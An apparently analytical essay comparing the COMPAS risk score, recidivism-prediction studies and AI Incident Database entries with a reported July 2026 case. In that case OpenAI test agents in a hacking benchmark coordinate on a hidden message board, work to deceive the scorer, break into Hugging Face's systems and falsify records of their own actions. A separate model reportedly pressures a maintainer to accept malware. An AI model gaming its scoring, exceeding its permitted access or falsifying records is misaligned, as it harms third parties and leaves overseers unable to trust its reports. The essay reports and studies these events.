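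The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, the predictions are perfect, or the score is useless because it labels nobody high risk. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that give each person a probability instead of a label. Their three conditions were that people with the same score reoffend equally often in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that non-reoffenders do too. An imperfect score cannot meet all three when base rates differ.

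The formula applies however the predictions are made. A judge who ignored COMPAS and sorted defendants into dangerous and safe by instinct would also have a false positive rate, a false negative rate and a PPV for each group, and the same equation would connect them. The same constraint would apply to a neural network unless it made no mistakes.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in Broward County came from base rates. Combining the white defendants' PPV and false negative rate with the black defendants' base rate gives a false positive rate of 38 per cent, compared with the white defendants' 23. That difference accounts for about 15 points of the 21-point gap between the groups. The rest arises because the score correctly flagged a larger share of black reoffenders, partly offset by its slightly higher PPV for black defendants. The formula shows that some disparity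 was unavoidable given these base rates. But the base rates count arrests, so the 15 points include any bias in policing, and the formula doesn't show that the arrest records were fair.

### Loomis and the secret weights

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk, and the judge referred to them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe kept its method secret.

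The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's challenge in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It emphasised that the scores were only advisory and that he could check the answers and records that went into them. It also held that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required presentence reports to carry a written warning. As Rudin and colleagues recount, the warning must state that the company has used its proprietary rights to keep the weights and the calculation secret.

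The law professor Brandon Garrett pointed out the irony that the court relied on the judge's freedom to discount the score, even though the judge knew no more than the defence about how Northpointe had calculated it. If Loomis had just completed a drug treatment programme, for example, a judge who wanted to allow for this would have needed some idea of how much his age and record had already added to the score.

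Northpointe has replied that every agency using the scores has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process, but that doesn't give defendants access. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe also described the model as logistic regression with a small set of transformed variables. They wonder why the company's lawyers fought so hard to protect something so simple.

If Northpointe published the weights and explained how it treats age and scores the questionnaire, a defence lawyer could recalculate a client's violence score on one sheet of paper. Trade-secret claims prevented this, not the complexity of the formula. Publishing every parameter of a large neural network would still leave the lawyer without a usable explanation. The remedy for COMPAS is disclosure, which a court or legislature could order. Rudin and colleagues noted that by 2020 Northpointe was trying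 to make its model public under a patent.

Secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes harder to find. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low scores. Outsiders could not tell whether these scores came from data-entry errors, calculation errors or a correctly applied formula that gives a criminal record little weight. The researchers also cite documented cases of people who received wrong scores because of errors in their criminal records and had no way to correct the scores after the decision.

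### A harm that depends on the measure

Almost anyone would call a wrong score caused by a typing error an accident, because nobody wanted it and everyone agrees on the right answer once someone finds the error. If Flores and colleagues are right about the pretrial cases, the county's choice of scale was also an ordinary mistake, though one made by the people who used the software.

The racial disparity is harder to classify, because people who agree on every figure in ProPublica's error table can still disagree about whether the score failed. It resembles a specification failure in that Northpointe fitted the weights to predict new offences, and nothing in that task required equal false positive rates. Setting a lowest acceptable price would have filled the gap in the 2010 sell program's instruction, but adding equal false positive rates to COMPAS would mean accepting labels that are right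 less often in one group, or missing more of that group's reoffenders. People who care most about predictive parity could then call the new score a failure because its task didn't require that.

An accident also has to be unintended, and it is doubtful how long the disparity in COMPAS's errors remained so. ProPublica cites a 2006 study of another risk score, which wrongly classified 43 per cent of African Americans and 28 per cent of white people as high risk. In its 2012 guide, Northpointe disputed a 2008 study that found COMPAS's accuracy varied by ethnicity. The objection was fair, since the study included only one white reoffender, but it shows that the company already knew of the concern. After 2016, any court that kept the same scores and cut-offs could have known the likely error rates, and a disparity that began as an oversight can become a policy even if the formula stays the same.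 Brenner (2020), who examines such tools under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, discusses continued use as a possible sign of intent, separately from the case of a malicious designer.

It is also uncertain how much harm the scores caused. ProPublica compared scores with later arrests and did not measure how many people stayed in jail because of a wrong score. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, so on his account the score was not a but-for cause of the sentence. Other judges may have kept people in jail because of an 8 that should have been a 4. To find out how often this happened, researchers would need to know what judges decide in similar cases without a score, but everyone in ProPublica's data had one.

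## Recidivism prediction with simpler and more complex models

Courts could replace the COMPAS formula with a more complex model to make the same predictions about the same defendants. If the new model made far fewer mistakes, or divided them differently between groups, then part of the harm would have come from an old-fashioned technique. Researchers have made several comparisons of this kind. They have also tested simpler methods, using untrained people and a formula with two inputs.

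### Four hundred people and a two-input formula

Dressel and Farid took 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data, wrote a short description of each and divided them into 20 sets of 50. They recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned 20 of them to each set. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* lists the seven facts in each description: sex, age, the charge, its degree, and the numbers of adult priors, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. The descriptions did not mention race. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned after each answer whether they were right. They earned $1, plus $5 if they got more than 65 per cent right.

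Dressel and Farid also fitted their own models to the Broward data. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the results for a logistic regression on the same seven facts and describes another that used only age and number of previous convictions.

| Predictor | Facts used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One participant, on average | 7 | 62% |
| Majority of 20 participants | 7 | 67% |
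| Majority of 20 other participants, who also knew the defendant's race | 8 | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | its own inputs | 65% |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 67% |

A nonlinear classifier, which can pick up curved relationships and combinations of facts that a plain logistic regression misses, did no better.

The participants and COMPAS also made similar errors. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that both had a false positive rate near 40 per cent for black defendants and below 30 per cent for white defendants. The two-input formula had almost the same disparity. Neither the formula nor the first group of participants had information about race, so the disparity must have come through the other facts. The most likely one is criminal record, since black defendants had 4.95 priors on average and white defendants 2.59, according to IEEE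 Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*.

The crowd and COMPAS were about equally accurate but often made different predictions. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that they agreed on 69.2 per cent of the defendants, so they disagreed about 308 people. Given their overall accuracy, the crowd must have been right about roughly 163 of these and COMPAS about the other 145. Both were wrong about roughly 185 more defendants. Replacing COMPAS with the crowd would hardly have changed the number of mistakes, but almost a third of the defendants would have received a different prediction.

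### The maker's reply and a rejoinder

Besides disputing the number of inputs, equivant suspected that Dressel and Farid had fitted and tested the two-input formula on the same data. A formula tested this way can look more accurate than it is because it has adapted to chance patterns in the data, a problem called overfitting. The company also said that the study added to evidence that COMPAS reaches an AUC of 0.70, a common standard for risk scores. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so guessing gives 0.5.

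Overfitting is unlikely to explain much here, because a formula with two inputs has only three numbers to adjust. In a later replication, a logistic regression fitted to 6,214 Broward defendants was right 68 per cent of the time when tested on 1,000 others. The company could still object that all the defendants came from one county. Its other argument, that COMPAS meets the usual standard, is weaker. That may well be true, but a court that pays for COMPAS might expect better predictions than age and previous convictions can provide.

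Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, defended risk scores in general and said they had no ties to Northpointe. They pointed out that COMPAS beat the average participant by a small but statistically significant margin. They mainly objected that the experiment made the task too easy for people. Participants saw almost only good predictors, whereas a judge also reads about a defendant's family, health and finances and hears from the victim. Participants also learned from 50 rounds of feedback, which judges almost never get.

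### When formulas beat people

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues tested these objections with 645 new participants, who made 32,250 predictions. They chose at random who would receive feedback, and asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They also varied the base rate. In the 1,000 Broward cases, 48 per cent of defendants were rearrested for any offence, but only 11 per cent for a violent one. Two further datasets, from users of another risk score called the LSI-R, had base rates of 29 and 9 per cent. For the LSI-R cases, some participants saw only a few basic facts, while others also read about ten further risk factors, such as education, work and drug use.

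Lin and colleagues got nearly the same result as the original study when they kept the conditions similar. Participants were right 64 per cent of the time with feedback and 62 per cent without it, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS.

The results for violent offences were very different. COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right 89 per cent of the time, participants with feedback 83 per cent, and participants without feedback only 60 per cent. The instructions repeatedly gave all participants the base rate, but those without feedback still predicted far too many arrests. This kind of mistake has little effect on accuracy when about half the defendants reoffend. If someone answers "yes" for 45 people out of 100, all of those answers could be right if 48 people reoffend, but at least 34 must be wrong if only 11 do.

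The 89 per cent is no better than a program that always answered "no" would achieve, so Lin and colleagues also checked how well each predictor ranked people by risk. In the LSI-R data with the 9 per cent base rate, when participants had the longer descriptions and no feedback, the half of the group they thought riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who went back to prison. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74 per cent, and the riskiest half according to a logistic regression contained 80 per cent. The gap was smaller in the other LSI-R dataset, where the figures were 57 per cent for participants, 62 for the LSI-R and 66 for the regression. The extra facts in the longer descriptions improved the regression's ranking but did little to improve the participants' rankings.

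Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. But both sets of figures can be right. People did about as well as a formula when they had a few strong predictors, about half the defendants reoffended, and they got feedback on their guesses. They did worse when they had to weigh many facts, or when reoffending was rare and they got no feedback. Conditions in court are usually more like these, so the 2018 result is a poor reason to prefer a judge's unaided guess to a score. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that some commentators have used the result to argue that statistical instruments are no more accurate than lay judgment.

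### Formulas against trained models

Lin and colleagues compared people with formulas but fitted nothing more complex than logistic regression, so their study does not show whether a more complex trained model would predict recidivism better than a simple formula. Dressel and Farid's nonlinear classifier provides some evidence, and Farid concluded from it that COMPAS had reached a ceiling in sophistication, according to GCN (2018). GCN also reports that a team under Cynthia Rudin matched COMPAS with rules about age, sex and prior convictions that would fit on a business card, so a clerk could apply them without a computer.

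Wider comparisons also mostly find that simple models predict about as well as complex ones. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), a paper on modelling court cases, cites 2023 work in which simple models, some short enough to fit on one page, were as accurate as black-box models on pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky and more accurate than COMPAS. A 2022 review, *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, found that logistic regression performed about as well as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports "mixed" evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods.

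The clearest exception comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that new models were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi. This does not show that complexity produced the improvement, because newly fitted simple formulas have also beaten COMPAS. The paper also found that many equally accurate models gave different predictions for the same person, much as the crowd and COMPAS did in Broward County.

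Tests of language models give little reason to expect much more accurate predictions from the same facts. Chun, Elkins and Lee (2026), in *AgenticSimLaw*, used 1,412 records from a US survey of young people. Police had arrested 28 per cent of these people again within three years. The researchers turned 27 facts about each person into plain statements and asked language models for a prediction. Either a single model answered or three agents debated the case as prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge. The 16 models in the main group had 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small for 2026. Chun and colleagues report that debate gave more stable results than single prompts, but the scores of conventional methods in the same study suggest that the facts had little predictive value. The most accurate of these methods, a random forest, was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for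 answering "no" for everyone. The best AUC was 0.66.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a language model to make predictions about defendants whose cases had gone to different judges. The researchers hoped its general knowledge about reoffending would help, but its predictions explained nothing beyond what the existing variables already did. Those variables were poor predictors in this dataset, so it was a hard test for any method.

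### Flaws that a better method would leave in place

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting their future as accurately as possible. They argue that the main flaws of these algorithms do not depend on the method used. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, likewise look for flaws in how developers formulate the problem and in the data they use.

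The recidivism results support much of this argument. Untrained people, COMPAS and a two-input formula produced similar disparities, and the arithmetic that links error rates to base rates applies to any imperfect predictor. A model trained to predict arrests also inherits the errors and biases in the arrest records. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn in *It’s COMPASlicated* that pretrial datasets contain many measurement biases and errors, although researchers often use ProPublica's data as a benchmark for new algorithms. A model that fits such data more closely may just reproduce the errors more closely. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* deals with part of this problem by predicting new convictions instead of arrests, but that changes the task, and a regression could be trained on convictions just as easily as a neural network.

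*Interventions over Predictions* (2017) raises another objection, that forecasting individual crime does little to break cycles that the justice system helps to cause. It proposes using machine learning to look for the causes of crime instead. Holsinger and colleagues, who defend risk scores, make the related point that a formula based on age and past convictions identifies nothing that a probation officer can help change, unlike the needs scales in COMPAS. By this standard, the two-input formula is worse than COMPAS, even though it is just as accurate.

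The argument is weakest on accuracy. If the Catalan models are more accurate than RisCanvi, replacing the tool could spare some prisoners a wrong label, and they would have reason to care about that even if every other objection remained. Abandoning algorithms would not remove the flaws either, because judges would still be guessing who will reoffend, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that such guesses could be worse.

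### What a more complex model could change

Changing the inputs could make the most difference, since Farid's ceiling may apply only to the facts in the Broward data. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studied a low-security correctional facility where the usual records predicted little. The researchers used a language model to measure features of residents' written exchanges, and these measures helped to predict who would reoffend. COMPAS does not analyse written text. A system that does could be more accurate, but it could also penalise people for how they write, and residents who knew about it might change their writing to get a better score.

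Complex models are also harder to explain, even when every parameter is public. Language models can produce an explanation in words, and the courtroom debates of Chun and colleagues leave a full transcript. However, the researchers warn that a transcript may be plausible without faithfully describing the reasoning, and they found no correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy. A defence lawyer could dispute every line of such a transcript without addressing what produced the prediction.

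Every method has trouble with unfamiliar cases, but the mistakes differ. *From Arraignment to Resolution* cites findings that recidivism models transfer poorly between jurisdictions and need refitting with local data. Suppose a man has 60 previous convictions and nobody in the training data had more than 30. A logistic regression extends its curve and gives him a higher risk than anyone in the training data, while a random forest treats him much like the people with 30. Anyone who knows the two methods can predict both results. A language model's answer may also depend on how someone words the man's description, and the only way to find out is to try many versions.

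## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents: a case with goal-directed systems

In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, look at the results and try something else, whereas a language model that estimates a defendant's risk only returns an answer. OpenAI's agents were goal-directed in a much fuller sense than the trading programs of 2010.

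Most of the evidence comes from two reports from August 2026. OpenAI's technical report also covers the two months before the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

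### From 7 to 21 July

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and use security flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a target program using one specified flaw, and was told that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

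On 7 July OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents. About 95 per cent of those later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers had not intended this, but they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken through the specified flaw.

The next day, some agents found that they could leave messages for one another. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

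Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required data without using the flaw. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail them. Over the next days, they devoted most of their joint work to finding ways to deceive this scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the data.

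The agents searched for clues about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face, and they broke in on 11 July. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, and about 700 took part in all. They gained control of parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and made it public on 21 July.

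Later disclosures mostly added incidents. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties about unwanted activity by its models and was still conducting its review. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still regarded the July break-in as the most severe case. METR's figures have held up so far. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) repeated them unchanged in November, along with the investigators' caveats.

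### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported a month earlier in late July, was that the agents wanted to steal answers from Hugging Face's datasets so that they could pass. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

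The main evidence for this is the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The investigators examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30. The two motives are hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt could contain a solution or reveal how the scorer had judged it. Some agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help and joined hoping to find something useful.

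It is also uncertain whose goal the agents were pursuing. A quarter of the 100 agents mentioned an assignment from another agent, and one researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Some may therefore have treated messages on the board as instructions. Others volunteered to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but could give the other agents useful information. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this unless it thought it had already failed. Several volunteers did think so, but at least one had a large budget left and hesitated before agreeing. In their written reasoning, the volunteers described this as altruism or fairness, but a trained habit of cooperation could produce the same words.

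The chain of thought may not reflect what produced the behaviour, a problem Chun and colleagues also raised about their simulated courtroom debates. There was also far too much of it for the three investigators to read. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not have time to check in detail how it had classified the 100 agents.

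We can also learn little about agents in general from the sample, because it includes only those that used the message board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were at most 6 per cent of them. If the impossible tasks were also spread evenly, at least 6,000 agents had one, and most of them never joined the board. They may not have found it, or they may have given up or cheated alone.

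OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. But they could not run the research model, so they could not change an agent's situation and see whether it acted differently, as Dou and colleagues had done with their trading programs. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports on a later, separate dispute in which OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the company cited the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three broke rules on confidential information and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns.

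### Compared with the 2010 sell program

People chose every part of the sell program's method, including the 9 per cent and the decision to ignore the price. The agents chose their own methods, although OpenAI had told them which one to use. Their case differs from a specification failure because the instruction included that restriction but the scoring did not enforce it.

When the exchange paused trading in 2010, the sell program had no alternative plan and afterwards followed the same rule, whereas OpenAI's agents kept changing their approach. OpenAI discovered a serious compromise of its test environment on 5 July, wiped a message board that agents had been using, and tightened access before it resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day, agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained while agents were using the earlier board, so it may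 have learned the idea there. But some agents that lost access on 13 July simply reported the loss to the others or waited for access to return.

The agents sent each other requests, files and assignments, whereas the trading programs of 2010 affected each other only through orders, prices and volumes. One agent took over another's notes and became a coordinator. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced to it. The agents also developed a system of vetoes. One asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The system was not very reliable, as another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and then went ahead.

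Anyone who read the sell program's rule beforehand could have worked out that it would sell faster as volume rose, regardless of price, but not that buyers would disappear at 2:45. Reading an agent's code would have revealed much less, because its behaviour comes from training. Someone who carefully reviewed the test's set-up might have found the impossible tasks and the weak isolation without foreseeing a joint attack on another company. The behaviour of other OpenAI agents in May was a better guide, because they had already left each other messages and got onto the internet without permission.

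### What the older cases could have taught

Someone who knew only the Flash Crash and COMPAS could have foreseen part of this. The agents ran on just two models and had similar tasks, so hundreds of them were likely to choose the same action, much as a falling price triggered many stop-loss orders in 2010. The agents also acted faster than people responded. The attack had ended six days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious.

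Anyone who knew the earlier cases would also have recognized the confusion of a measure with a goal, from the sell program's use of volume and COMPAS's use of arrests. OpenAI used a passing score to measure hacking skill, and many agents pursued the score instead. Weak containment also had a precedent, since the exchange's pause in 2010 stopped trading in the futures but not in individual shares.

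The older cases would have been a poor guide to the methods the agents chose. The sell program could only sell futures, and COMPAS could only produce scores, so a list of possible harms could start from those outputs. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so a list of possible harms from a set of hacking exercises might not have included it. The older systems also did not divide up work or spend days looking for a way round an obstacle.

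The Flash Crash and COMPAS cases also gave no reason to distrust the records. Investigators of the Flash Crash could assume that the sell program had not altered the exchange's trading data. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed a more skilful one. When the agents reasoned about falsifying records, their target was the automated scorer and only rarely people, but a successful falsification could still have misled investigators.

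Readers who followed AI research had more background for understanding the break-in. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a natural result of two known facts: AI models had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years, and they had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans.

### Human decisions

Some critics think focusing on the agents lets OpenAI off too lightly. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) quotes Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, as saying, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." In his view, the AI followed the instructions in its prompt and did not go rogue. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that industry critics blame many of the year's incidents on security lapses at the companies.

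OpenAI's own account gives them plenty of support. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, heavy activity by the agents caused an outage, which led to the discovery of 5 July. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about and resumed testing two days later, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the importance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Knight Capital's staff had likewise failed to act on warning emails in 2012.

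The scoring may have been another human mistake. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent got the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a failure 0. An agent with an impossible task gets 0 if it admits defeat, but its expected score is 0.05 if it cheats with a 5 per cent chance of success. If getting caught scored −1 instead, cheating would have the higher expected score only if its chance of success were above 50 per cent. The scoring explains the behaviour only if earlier training had already taught the models to pursue scores, which Knox's analysis of one test cannot establish.

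Most of these decisions probably pass the but-for test. Wijk and colleagues think the normal safeguards would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. If staff had stopped testing until they understood the message board, the attack would probably not have happened when it did. But the agents' behaviour also passes the test, because agents that reported the task was impossible and stopped would have harmed nobody, even in the same badly configured environment.

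Cools made his claim that the system followed its instructions in July, before the reports came out, and it fits poorly with their findings. The instructions restricted each agent to one flaw in one target. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that the investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were not allowed, and none concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

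*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the attack to a malfunction. That word would suit Knight Capital's Power Peg better, because OpenAI wanted its agents to find ways past security, though only in the programs it had given them.

OpenAI's configuration also can't explain similar persistence in another company's model. The Associated Press timeline describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. Anthropic told the model it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift" the model away from the attack. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to do such things.

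## The AI Incident Database: how the two events are recorded

The editors of the AI Incident Database had to decide whether the Flash Crash and COMPAS involved AI, which nobody disputes for OpenAI's agents. They admitted both, the Flash Crash as Incident 28 and COMPAS as Incidents 11 and 40. Researchers and policy writers take examples and statistics from the database, so the quality of these entries matters. All three contain errors, and none gives reasons for treating the software as AI.

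### Where the first entries came from

The AI Incident Database follows the example of air safety. American airlines must report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, but AI had no similar requirement when the database began, so its editors relied on events that the popular or research press had covered. *Initial Collection Methodology* explains how they found these events. Yampolskiy, whose 2016 list includes both the Flash Crash and COMPAS, and another contributor, Olsson, supplied the first links. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, took key words from these links, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. Some results were excluded because they were hypothetical or academic, or because no real harm had occurred.

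Judging by their numbers (11, 28 and 40), all three entries seem to date from this first collection. If so, the Flash Crash's inclusion in both Yampolskiy's list and the database probably reflects only one person's judgement. The search method would not have corrected a mistaken inclusion, since a search for "flash crash" finds articles about the crash whether or not the software was AI. The editors have also used a trading "flash crash" as an example of an incident, so they evidently did not consider it a borderline case.

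### Incident 28

Several fields in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 28* conflict with the findings on the crash.

| Field | Incident 28 | Findings on the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 8 May 2010 | 6 May 2010 |
| Cause | "A modified algorithm" | A large sale by a program that followed trading volume probably set off the fall |
| Data inputs | Stock price, trading volume | The sell program used volume and ignored price |
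| Level of autonomy | Medium: a person oversees what the system does | The sell program placed its own orders and kept selling throughout the crash |
| End user | Amateur | The sell program and the high-frequency programs served professionals, though many ordinary investors had placed stop-loss orders |
| Laws implicated | Fraud | Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing, which did not establish that he caused the crash |

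The mistake about data inputs is the most serious, because it credits the program with the very input whose absence made it dangerous.

The Flash Crash page states that Navinder Sarao, Waddell & Reed and Barclays Capital allegedly "developed and deployed an AI system". Sarao and Waddell & Reed used separate programs, not a joint system, and the page does not explain what Barclays did. The COMPAS page uses the same sentence with other names, so the site evidently fills in a template. Every such page therefore includes the words "AI system", whether or not anyone has established that the software was AI.

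The entry probably emphasizes Sarao because 16 of its 30 attached reports date from 2015, the year of his arrest. The official report by the CFTC and SEC is also attached, so a reader who opens it can correct the summary.

One classification scheme on the page concerns technique. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) calls it the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, one of the two most prominent on the site. It lists "regression" as the potential technology, and the annotator cites two passages in support. One gives the time and length of the crash, and the other describes how the main market makers "just stopped automatically taking the other side of everyone else's trades". Neither mentions a statistical method. The annotator adds that the label is valid only if the software suggested prices automatically. The sell program chose quantities, not prices.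 The market makers' systems did set prices, and some may have used regression, but the official report does not explain how they worked.

Another classification, which the page marks as machine-generated, puts the crash under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", with AI as the main cause and the intent as "intentional". This would make the crash misuse rather than an accident. The classification fits Sarao's spoofing fairly well, except that the manipulator was a person. Waddell & Reed's sale was a hedge, so the classification does not fit it.

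A stored test copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 28* lists "machine learning" among the techniques and "Overfitting, Gaming Vulnerability" as potential technical failures. The live page had neither field in September 2026, so these labels should not be cited as the database's current position. They are also doubtful, because only a model fitted to data can overfit, and neither the 9 per cent rule nor Sarao's order-moving function was one. The copy also describes Sarao as driving prices up by placing orders to buy shares, but the American complaint concerned orders to sell futures.

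### Incidents 11 and 40

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 11* covers ProPublica's findings. According to its description, the algorithm was twice as likely to wrongly label a black person as high risk, and twice as likely to wrongly label a white person as low risk. The first figure is about right, but the second is closer to 1.7 times. The description credits ProPublica with these claims but leaves out Northpointe's reply. *Technical Response to Northpointe*, by ProPublica, points out that this reply concerned predictive values, not error rates. At least one of the 15 attached reports, "ProPublica Is Wrong In Charging Racial Bias In An Algorithm", disputes ProPublica's conclusion.

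For COMPAS, the template sentence lists the developers and deployers as Northpointe and "AI-enabled decision support systems", although the second is a category of software. It omits Broward County, which used the scores. The page also rates COMPAS's autonomy as medium, but its definition of "low" is that the system supports a decision and a human makes it, as when a judge reads a score before sentencing.

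The COMPAS page lists the data input as a "137-question survey", the figure that caused confusion elsewhere. It lists the type of failure as "Unknown/unclear", which is reasonable because people still disagree about whether the disparity is a failure. The machine classification is unintentional unfair discrimination. Under the automated scheme, COMPAS is therefore something like an accident, while the Flash Crash is something like a crime.

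Incident 40 in the AI Incident Database is about the Dartmouth study. According to its short description, COMPAS was less accurate than untrained evaluators, which is true of their majority vote but not of the average participant. According to the full description, participants rated risk from 1 to 10, but they actually made yes-or-no predictions.

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* taxonomy codes this entry as an "accident", a "near miss" and "minor". It reserves "accident" for harm that arose, or very likely arose, because a system acted unexpectedly. But the Dartmouth researchers compared predictions about old cases whose outcomes were already known, so the comparison brought no defendant close to harm. The scores themselves may well have harmed people, but that harm belongs to Incident 11. The entry also seems to conflict with the rule for the database's first collection, which excluded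 academic results.

Even the date is uncertain. The taxonomy gives 17 January 2018, when the study appeared. *Accused people*, an AI Incident Database page that groups incidents by who was harmed, gives 23 May 2016 for both COMPAS entries, before the study existed.

### Applying the Editor's Guide

The editors admitted these entries under earlier rules. Version 2 of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 1 October 2026) sets out the current ones. It defines AI by capability and includes machine abilities that people commonly associate with human intelligence, such as prediction, classification, perception, pattern recognition, reasoning, and producing or understanding language. An AI system is the whole arrangement in which these abilities play a meaningful part, and it may include sensors, databases, rules and human operators.

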